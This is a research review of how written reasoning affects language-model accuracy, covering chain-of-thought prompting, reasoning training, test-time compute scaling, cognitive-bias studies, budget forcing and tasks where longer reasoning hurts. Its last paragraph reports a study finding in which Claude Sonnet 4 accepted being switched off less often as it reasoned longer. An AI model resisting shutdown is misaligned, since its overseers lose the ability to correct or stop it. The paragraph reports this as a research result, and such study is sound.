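Liu and colleagues suggest reasons why the human pattern did not carry over to the other three tasks. In the contradiction task, one statement says that B is always true if A is, and the other may say that A is true and B is not. The human participants had no training in logic, but models have been trained on a great deal of it. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of these problems, although Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. In the cup task, people benefit from imagining the movement, which models probably cannot do with or without chain of thought.

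In the original apartment study, people saw 48 facts for four seconds each and chose better after a distraction than after deliberation. A language model can reread every fact and add up the advantages. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 81% of the time without chain of thought and 95% with it. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with chain of thought because it often failed to give an answer.

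Liu and colleagues also tested whether human failures are a useful guide to where models will fail. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, and none had as large an average loss as their own results. The calculation treats the 50 results as independent, although many share a task or a model. Because the researchers deliberately looked for failures, their results cannot show how often reasoning does harm in ordinary use.

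Most of these models were not reasoning models, so the losses may not apply to later systems. But *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense trick questions, found mixed effects with more recent models. Extended thinking helped on questions where the literal reading misses what the speaker wants, but hurt on some questions about everyday physics and some that depend on the scope of a word. The paper attributes the harm to further deliberation, which sometimes leads the model to abandon a correct first answer.

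### Training models towards fast or slow answers

Prompting relies on a model's existing habits, but Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) changed those habits in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*. They built a dataset of 2,000 questions covering ten mental shortcuts, such as overconfidence and anchoring (relying too much on the first number or option seen). Each question had an intuitive and a deliberate answer. On whether fasting diets work, for example, the intuitive answer mentions fit celebrities, while the deliberate one brings up scientific evidence and individual health. GPT-4o wrote most of the material, and an expert revised about a fifth of the answers.

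The researchers then trained copies of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one style or the other. Before training, they made the two kinds of answer about equally long, at 82 and 84 tokens on average, so that the models would not learn to prefer longer text.

Deliberate training improved arithmetic. With one training method, Llama's score rose from 82.5% to 89.9% on a set of addition and subtraction problems, but only from 78.5% to 79.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Intuitive training usually lowered arithmetic scores, in one case by 13 points.

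Ziabari and colleagues also report that intuitive training is better for common sense, but the gains over the original models were only 0.1 to 1.4 points. Most of the gap between intuitive and deliberate training came from models getting worse after deliberate training. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, Llama lost 6.7 points with one deliberate training method and 0.2 with the other. This difference suggests that the training method mattered as well as the style of thinking.

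The models trained on deliberate answers gave lower probabilities to the tokens they wrote and used more hedging words such as "might" when they restated their reasoning. On common-sense questions, the models trained on intuitive answers committed to an answer more often. Some of this may be imitation of tone, since the intuitive training answers included phrases like "obviously effective". The experiment shows that a style of answering can carry over to unrelated tasks, but it is weaker evidence on the value of extra tokens because the training answers had equal lengths.

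*Thinker*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, combines both kinds of thinking in one model. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, divide each problem into four stages:

1. The model answers within 1,000 tokens.
2. It checks that answer, using up to 6,000 tokens.
3. If it rejects the answer, it tries again with up to 6,000 more.
4. During training only, it summarises a successful second attempt in at most 1,000 tokens, so that its fast answers improve.

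Each stage has its own reward. The reward for checking prevents a model from approving everything. If a share *p* of fast answers is correct, recognising a correct answer earns 1 − *p* and recognising a wrong one earns *p*. With *p* = 0.8, approving every answer earns an average of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and rejecting every answer earns the same, compared with 0.32 for perfect checking.

Chung and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, using two models with 1.5 billion weights. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was:

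| Starting model | Ordinary training | *Thinker*, all stages | *Thinker*, fast answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9% | 49.8% | 37.6% |

For the first model, the fast stage alone did better than ordinary training with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The second model, which had already learned to reason at length from another model's traces, gained 12 points from the slower stages. Good fast answers also helped the later stages. When the researchers replaced the second model's fast answers with those it gave before this training, its final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3%.

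The four-stage model generally wrote more than the ordinary one, partly because it kept repeating its checks. It could use up to 13,000 tokens when answering, and this higher limit may explain some of the gain. However, Chung and colleagues found that 8,000 tokens worked best for ordinary training of the second model. They did not test whether the method helps larger models.

### Cognitive biases in current reasoning models

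If a reasoning trace works like human deliberation, longer traces should weaken the biases that psychologists attribute to intuition. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this on seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The test used 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number or whether the options were described in terms of losses or gains.

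The bias score is the change in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. If an irrelevant detail moves the average answer from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. The score is positive if the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers and negative if it moves in the opposite direction.

Reasoning did not reduce the size of the effects. The reasoning models were slightly more affected than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031 on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). Within each model, longer reasoning traces were not reliably associated with smaller effects. Only anchoring clearly went in the same direction as in people, with a score of 0.16. Framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, was reversed, with a score of −0.34. Telling the models to restate every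 number before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions that tested it, but only by 0.015 on average, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Some models used far fewer reasoning tokens than the limits allowed, and others exceeded the limits. With limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The study therefore mainly compares a few hundred reasoning tokens with none, and provides little evidence about very long reasoning.

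The measure is also debatable. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised expected value would show the reversed loss aversion found in these models. Measuring bias by the size of the score would then count a defensible choice as bias, and reasoning could increase the score by making the model more consistent.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports a benefit in a different experiment, in which 14 models played a game. The player pays to uncover prize values in a table and then picks a basket. The researchers added nudges, such as a preselected basket, a randomly suggested one or a highlighted row. People accepted the preselected basket 88% of the time, while several models accepted it 99% or 100% of the time. The stronger reasoning models mostly responded to the nudges about as much as people did.

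Cherep and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. More effort generally made the models less likely to accept a preselected basket or one suggested early on. GPT-5 accepted the preselected basket 99% of the time at minimal effort, but at medium effort it did so less often than people did. It chose the basket suggested at the start 64% of the time at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, compared with 35% for people. The improvement required many more tokens and was incomplete, as the models still looked first at the highlighted row more often than people did when another row was more useful.

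The two studies may differ because the game has a score, which lets a model work out whether another look is worth its price and whether the suggested basket is good. In Kraishan's decisions, a model has no comparable calculation to reveal the influence of an irrelevant number.

Resisting a nudge is also not always better, because the preselected basket was usually a good choice. Nearly all models earned about as much as people when given one. Trials with random suggestions were a better test of judgement, and most models earned less than people in them, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 matched people's earnings.

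### Trace length and human response time

A team led by Evelina Fedorenko at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether models write more on the problems that take people longer. They gave people and models the same seven types of problem. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's speed depends on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

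Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation in that study between the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces and human response times averaged 0.57 within a type of problem, which means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times. Across types the correlation was 0.97, but this is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven averages.

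Reading time could explain some of this match, since a longer question takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) addresses this in a study of choosing the best explanation for a set of facts. Question length correlated with people's response time at 0.67, but reasoning tokens from the open model GPT-OSS-120B were still strongly related to response time after the researchers adjusted for length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports the same pattern for questions of judgement, with people taking longer and models reasoning more on harder dilemmas about which online content to remove.

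Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on reasoning effort, using two sizes of GPT-OSS and six types of problem. The average correlation was almost identical at low, medium and high effort. But the effort setting barely changed trace length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other problems, so this was a weak test of what happens when a model reasons more. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how much the model writes on each question.

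Critics doubt that the match reveals much about thinking. Vankov and colleagues point to long traces on problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and argue that models may have learned to be wordy. Hu and Wang reply that trace length follows fine differences in difficulty. Harder arithmetic, such as adding three numbers instead of two, produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Dujmović, another critic, argues that two systems can behave alike but work by different mechanisms. The MIT researchers accept that their evidence does not show a shared mechanism. They think the models probably compute in an abstract form and not in the written words, because traces can contain errors or nonsense and still end in the right answer.

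Training also affects the match. In an earlier experiment that Hu and Wang describe, the reasoning lengths of models trained by reinforcement learning had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for smaller models trained to imitate their traces. The smaller models had learned to produce long reasoning but were worse at using it when it was needed.

Even a perfect correlation between the number of tokens a model writes and human response times would not show that the extra tokens improve the answers. If the model wrote twice as much on every question, the correlation would stay the same whether or not the additional text helped.

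## Benchmark comparisons with and without reasoning

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, provide the best evidence that written reasoning raises accuracy. The gains are large in mathematics and programming. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the extra tokens, because the models that write the longest reasoning were also trained differently.

### From prompting to training

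In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted language models to reason in steps by including worked examples. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got similar behaviour without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Both methods change only the prompt, so the same model can answer the same questions with and without steps. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that chain of thought raised accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems by as much as 66.9 percentage points.

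Prompted models seldom check their work or back out of dead ends, partly because people who publish a solution usually leave those parts out. Reinforcement learning lets a model develop its own way of working. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o1, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described their method in detail. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text but had no training as a chatbot, and trained a first version called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

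1. The model writes 16 responses to a question, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. A program scores them. It compares a maths answer with the known solution and runs code against tests, and it also rewards the correct format.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the 16 responses.
4. Training makes the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable.

In step 3, the program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

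As Raschka (2026) emphasises in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the reward depends only on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning steps or their length. The traces still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them. Over the same period, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest maths students in American high schools, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, the developers doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

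That is good evidence that this model benefited from longer traces, although it was also getting better at using them. When Guo and colleagues tried the method on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, the responses got longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the final R1 went through more training stages, which included example conversations and rewards for helpfulness.

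### Reasoning models against their predecessors

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 that September with a comparison to GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. These are the AIME scores, including those of the early version, o1-preview:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

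A third method took o1 to 93%. The model wrote 1,000 answers to each problem and a trained scoring function ranked them. That score, 13.9 out of 15, would have put o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. (OpenAI's text gives GPT-4o 12%, which doesn't match its own table.)

The result most relevant to long reasoning is the 65-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 when each gives one answer. Voting and ranking widen the gap by using many answers to each question, and readers can easily confuse this gain with the gain from longer reasoning. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* points out that many people didn't realise the shaded part of each bar in OpenAI's charts stood for a 64-answer vote.

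Outside mathematics, the gains varied. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, o1 scored 90.8%, only slightly above GPT-4o's 88.0%, and o1-preview beat both with 92.3%. OpenAI also asked people to choose between answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote which. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested o1 and found only modest scores.

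DeepSeek's results allow a closer comparison, because R1 and the ordinary chatbot DeepSeek-V3 both started from V3-Base:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
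| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| IFEval | Following format instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 68.0% | 63.7% |

The big gains are in areas where DeepSeek could check and reward correct answers automatically and quickly. Tests on real software run slowly, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and it attributes the small improvement on those tasks to this.

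Memorised exam questions might explain some of the lead, since solutions to old exams circulate online. But R1 also averaged 11.3 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, while V3 averaged 3.3.

### Equal gains for multiplied compute

OpenAI's announcement also included a graph in which o1's AIME accuracy climbs steadily with test-time compute. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor. A straight line on such a graph has the form

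accuracy = *a* + *b* log₁₀(compute)

which means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same *b* points. If a model got 40% with 1,000 tokens and *b* were 20, it would need 10,000 tokens to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 80%. The first 20 points would cost 9,000 extra tokens and the next 20 would cost 90,000. On an ordinary axis the same line would rise steeply and then flatten. It also has to end somewhere, because accuracy cannot pass 100%.

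The curve for a recent model flattens even on a logarithmic axis. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at all five of its effort settings. The company's Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks. The last column comes from a separate test, the *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, in which the models produced a drawing from the same short prompt at each setting.

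| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Tokens for one drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 1,906 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 2,560 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 3,671 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 6,766 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 12,638 |

Going from low to medium effort roughly doubled the time and added 9 points, while going from extra high to max also doubled the time but added only 2. Time is only a rough measure of tokens used, and a combined score can hide a large gain on the few questions hard enough to need more reasoning. Still, most users would get most of the benefit from medium effort.

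The token counts come from a single prompt and include the code for the drawing, but they show that the effort settings are only loosely related to output length, as in Hu and Wang's experiment. GPT-5.6 Terra, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote 2,312 tokens at low effort, 2,302 at medium and 2,486 at high.

### Spending compute according to difficulty

If extra compute helps on some questions much more than others, giving every question the same amount is wasteful. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 500 competition problems with PaLM 2, a Google model. The researchers had the model answer each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often it was right.

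They then tried two ways of using more compute. In the first, a copy of the model trained to revise its own answers did so with up to four earlier attempts in its context. In the second, a verifier (a model trained to estimate whether a solution is on course) scored partial solutions, and a search continued only the promising ones. The baseline was to generate many independent answers and use the verifier to select one.

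Revision worked best on the easiest problems, where a first attempt was usually close. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, because a fresh start can lead the model to a different approach. The search helped at the third and fourth difficulty levels. On easy problems, a bigger search lowered accuracy because it found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, some of them padded with repetitive steps. No method made much progress at the fifth level.

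Revision also changed about 38% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. The model had been trained on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. Snell and colleagues dealt with this by choosing among all the versions, by vote or with the verifier, instead of always using the last.

Picking the best method for each difficulty level matched the baseline with as little as a quarter of the compute, for instance 64 answers instead of 256. But this excludes the compute used to estimate how hard a problem is. The 2,048 trial answers used for that are eight times the largest budget in the experiment, so the method saves compute only if difficulty can be estimated with much less.

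They also asked whether extra compute could replace a bigger model. A model with *M* times as many weights costs about *M* times as much to train and to run. If a developer keeps the small model and spends the whole difference on answering, the compute available for each question grows by a factor of

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

where *R* is the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it read in training. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. With *R* = 0.16, the small model can spend about 258 times as much on each question. With *R* = 22, as for a heavily used product, the factor is only about 16. On easy and medium problems the small model with extra compute generally won. On the hardest ones, especially with heavy use, the larger model was the better investment.

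*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen method of using extra computation at answer time, a model with 1 billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 maths problems, and a model with 7 billion beat both o1 and R1. The best method depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

Reasoning models can, to some extent, adjust the length of their reasoning to a problem's difficulty on their own. Without being instructed to, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems from 2024 maths competitions and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

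### Which subjects benefit

Most of the evidence so far concerns mathematics, because that is what researchers in the field usually test. Sprague and colleagues examined whether chain of thought also helps on other tasks. Among 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, it averaged 56.8%, against 56.1% for direct answers. Even this small difference overstates the benefit, because chain of thought uses more compute, and a fairer comparison would combine several direct answers.

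The researchers also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The clearest result was on MMLU, where as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response. An equals sign is a good marker of calculation, but it is of limited use for deciding in advance when to reason, because it may appear only in the response.

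Chain of thought brought a statistically significant gain, by a strict standard, in 59 of 182 comparisons on questions of knowledge, common sense and everyday reasoning. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, where maths questions account for most of the effect. Several others were on StrategyQA or on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries to be solved from motive, means and opportunity. The questions in both datasets were designed to need several steps.

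To find out why reasoning helps with calculation, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one problem, a headcount of 48 is 20% too high. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution gives 40. Models that wrote the plan as a short program and then answered at once missed much of the gain from reasoning. They did considerably better when they also worked through the plan step by step, and usually best when a computer ran the program. This agrees with the theoretical argument that written steps help by giving models room for sequential computation. A question such as where on a river you can catch water in an upright cup involves no such computation.

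These were ordinary models following a prompt, so the pattern might not survive in models trained to reason. Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, provide a partial check. They borrowed the language of fast and slow thinking and asked 15 open models to answer MMLU both ways. They treat the fast score as a measure of knowledge and the difference between the scores as the contribution of reasoning. Fourteen of the models were ordinary ones. The other, QwQ 32B, is a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their 13 subject groups:

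| Subject group | Average of all 15 models | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 | +22.7 |
| Physics | +11.5 | +16.9 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 | +12.6 |
| Philosophy | +1.8 | +19.7 |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 | +4.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | +10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | +4.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | −1.5 |

Sprague and colleagues' finding holds up well for the ordinary models. Mathematics was among the top three subjects for every model, while ten models got worse at political science. Yang and colleagues explain that a model that lacks a fact cannot derive it by reasoning, and that reasoning may lead it to abandon a correct guess.

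QwQ gained in 12 of the 13 groups. Its large gain in philosophy is only a partial exception, because that group includes formal logic and moral scenarios in which each question combines two separate ones. The gain in law is harder to attribute to calculation. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 improved on V3 in every subject of the harder MMLU-Pro, including the humanities, which surprised its developers. Reasoning training therefore seems to help in other subjects too, though mathematics still gains the most. However, one model on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence for this, and R1 differs from V3 in more than its reasoning traces.

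Yang and colleagues also separate the answers that slow thinking repairs from those it spoils. If a model gives a share *F* of right answers when thinking fast, the overall gain is

(1 − *F*) × (share of wrong answers corrected) − *F* × (share of right answers lost)

QwQ got 77.7% of answers right when it answered fast. With more reasoning, it corrected 54.6% of its errors, which added 12.2 points, and lost 5.5% of its right answers, which subtracted 4.3, for a net gain of 7.9 points. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size gained only 1.5 points. Most of the difference came from QwQ correcting more errors, since the ordinary model corrected just 33.9% of its errors but lost 6.8% of its right answers, only slightly more than QwQ.

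The smallest models, by contrast, often replaced right answers with wrong ones. LLaMA 1B did this with 52.6% of its right answers and corrected 29.4% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy barely changed. Yang and colleagues call this overthinking. Some of it is probably guesswork, because the model scored only 35% with four options to choose from. A model that guessed at random both times would lose 75% of its right answers and correct 25% of its wrong ones.

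### Training and tokens

Reinforcement learning on maths problems could make a model better at maths in general. If it does, the long reasoning traces of o1 and R1 explain less of the models' lead than people assume.

QwQ's fast and slow answers come from the same weights, so comparing them helps separate the effect of its training from the effect of writing out its reasoning. On MMLU, its fast answers were slightly less accurate than the ordinary Qwen model's, at 77.7% against 79.5%. Its training had evidently not made it better at answering directly, and it led only when it wrote out its reasoning. The comparison may be a little unfair to the fast answers, because a model that has learned to write a trace every time gets no practice at answering without one.

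Extra tokens improve accuracy much less in a model that has not been trained to reason at length. On the 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793. Guo and colleagues then sampled 16 answers per problem from GPT-4o and took a vote, using about 11,400 tokens per problem, but its score barely changed. Voting cannot replace sequential work, so GPT-4o might still have gained from a single long attempt, but it had not learned to produce one.

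A newer reasoning model can get better results with shorter traces. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index with fewer tokens. On a set of coding tasks, it scored 2 points higher with a third of the tokens. Plotting accuracy against length across these two models would make reasoning look harmful, but the models themselves also differ.

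Developers also decide which comparisons the public sees. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute unless it stated otherwise, so most of the published gaps show the largest gain that reasoning could give, at a cost few users would pay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the series on which o1 had done modestly. Those are remarkable results for a reasoning model, but readers can't tell from a single score near the ceiling how much reasoning it took. Outside testers can vary the effort only within the settings the developer offers, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off.

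## Experiments that vary how long one model reasons

Experiments that change only how much one model writes avoid the differences in training that complicate most benchmark comparisons. They do not remove the effect of difficulty, since a model tends to write its longest reasoning traces on its hardest questions.

### Separating length from difficulty

Length and difficulty are linked closely enough that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used long reasoning traces as a sign of difficulty when choosing training questions. To control for difficulty, researchers can collect five answers to each question, rank them by length, and compare the shortest answers across all questions with the longest. Even then, an answer may be long because the model made an early mistake.

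Researchers can instead set the length of the reasoning. They can ask for more or less of it in the prompt, but models follow such requests only loosely. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a stricter method called budget forcing. A reasoning model normally ends its trace with a special marker and then writes its answer. To shorten the trace, software inserts the marker early, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen the trace, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

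In one example, a model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to end its reasoning. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

### Forcing a model to continue

Muennighoff and colleagues used budget forcing on s1-32B, an ordinary Qwen model they had trained on 1,000 questions with traces written by a Google model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50.0% (15 of 30 problems) to 56.7% (17 of 30). The gain was 3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. AIME accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

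Their graphs also show accuracy climbing steadily as the budget grows, but *It's Not That Simple* (2025) attributes most or all of this climb to cutting traces short. Suppose a model normally needs 6,000 tokens for a problem. It will usually fail with a cap of 1,000 and do better with a cap of 4,000, because the higher cap cuts off fewer traces. Such a curve shows that interrupting the model lowers its accuracy, but not that reasoning past its usual stopping point would raise it. Results beyond that point were inconsistent, with the fourth "Wait" raising s1's score and the fifth lowering it.

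*Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, after training it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" made the model use more tokens but did not restore the gains from longer reasoning.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the method to make models reason for much longer. They tested three small models trained on R1's traces on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME. Accuracy rose and then fell in every setting. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

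This looks like the curve that Wu and colleagues predicted from errors accumulating over many steps, but Ghosal and colleagues have a different explanation. They think forced reasoning makes a model's answers more scattered, and that a little scatter can raise the average score by luck. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line. The model's answers have a spread of σₘ around their own centre, which is a distance *d* from the right answer. Scores fall off around the right answer with a spread of σᵣ. The average score is then

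exp(−*d*² / 2*S*) / √(2π*S*), where *S* = σₘ² + σᵣ²

When *d* = 3, σᵣ = 1 and σₘ = 0.5, nearly all answers miss and the average score is 0.010. Raising σₘ to 2.8 puts more answers near the target, and the score rises to 0.081. At σₘ = 10, the answers are so widely scattered that the score falls to 0.038. The centre of the answers is the same in all three cases, so the model has not become any better at the task.

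To test this, the researchers sampled several answers from the smallest model after each added "Wait". The answers became more varied, slowly at first and then steeply. This variation fits the later decline in accuracy well, but explains the early rise less convincingly. Maths answers are either right or wrong, so variation helps only where the model's usual answer is wrong, and lowers accuracy everywhere else. A model that is already right 82% of the time has more to lose than gain from it. Some of the improvement to 87% probably came from real corrections like the one in the raspberry example. Some may also have come from removing a limit on reasoning length, since the graphs include traces that the researchers had cut short.

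Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the tokens for several independent traces and taking a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens in total, this gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one trace forced to continue. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a vote over as many as 64 answers could not match s1-32B, but those answers came from the original Qwen model, before it was trained to reason at length. Because that vote did not use a reasoning model's answers, both results are consistent with letting a reasoning model finish on its own and using any leftover tokens for new attempts.

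### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons longer. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on five main tasks.

Two of the tasks are simple counting questions with distractions. In the first, for example, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The second uses snippets of Python code as the distraction. In the next two tasks, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study and sleep. One of these includes no examples, and the other includes 8 or 16 students with their grades. The fifth task uses logic-grid puzzles, in which the model works out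 from clues, for example, who has which job.

The researchers varied length in two ways. They asked for different amounts of reasoning in the prompt or through the effort setting, and they also ranked five unprompted answers to each question by length. These are the results for the three models that the paper discusses in most detail:

| Task | Asked to reason more | Longer of five answers to the same question |
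|---|---|---|
| Counting, maths distractions | Claude Opus 4 fell; o3 and R1 were steady | All three fell, R1 the most |
| Counting, code distractions | Opus 4 fell; o3 rose; R1 was steady | Opus 4 fell; o3 and R1 had no clear trend |
| Grades, no examples | Opus 4 and R1 got worse; o3 had no clear trend | No clear trend |
| Grades, with examples | All three were flat | All three were flat |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rose overall, but unevenly; o3 and R1 had no reliable trend | All three fell |

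On the logic puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on how it was measured. Opus 4 did better overall when asked to reason more, but when the researchers ranked its answers by length, the longer ones were worse. In the shortest traces, the model worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, it tried one arrangement after another and questioned earlier deductions, particularly when it ran into contradictions. We would expect this pattern if early mistakes made the traces longer, so the ranking is weak evidence that length made the answers worse.

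The counting results for Opus 4 are more persuasive, because accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning. It dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with maths distractions, and to about 80% with code distractions. R1's accuracy with five maths distractions fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it did not fall when the researchers asked for longer traces.

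In many of the failed traces, the model considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. OpenAI's models mostly ignored irrelevant details but were misled when a question looked familiar. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in a well-known probability puzzle, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1). All three models in the table tended to do better on such questions when extra distractions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, and the effect was clearest for o3.

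When predicting students' grades, Opus 4 started from the sensible assumption that hours of study mattered most. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As the reasoning budget grew, the model's predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples largely fixed this. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when chain of thought led models to sort vehicles by the wrong feature. A hint about the licence plates stopped chain of thought from hurting their performance.

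On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, however, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as traces grew. One of the four, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, so distractions do not always make long reasoning harmful. Because the researchers designed their main tasks to produce failures, the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

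The experiments also included questions about a model's own attitudes, which have no answer key. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it barely changed. Sonnet 4's longer traces often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real or simulated. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

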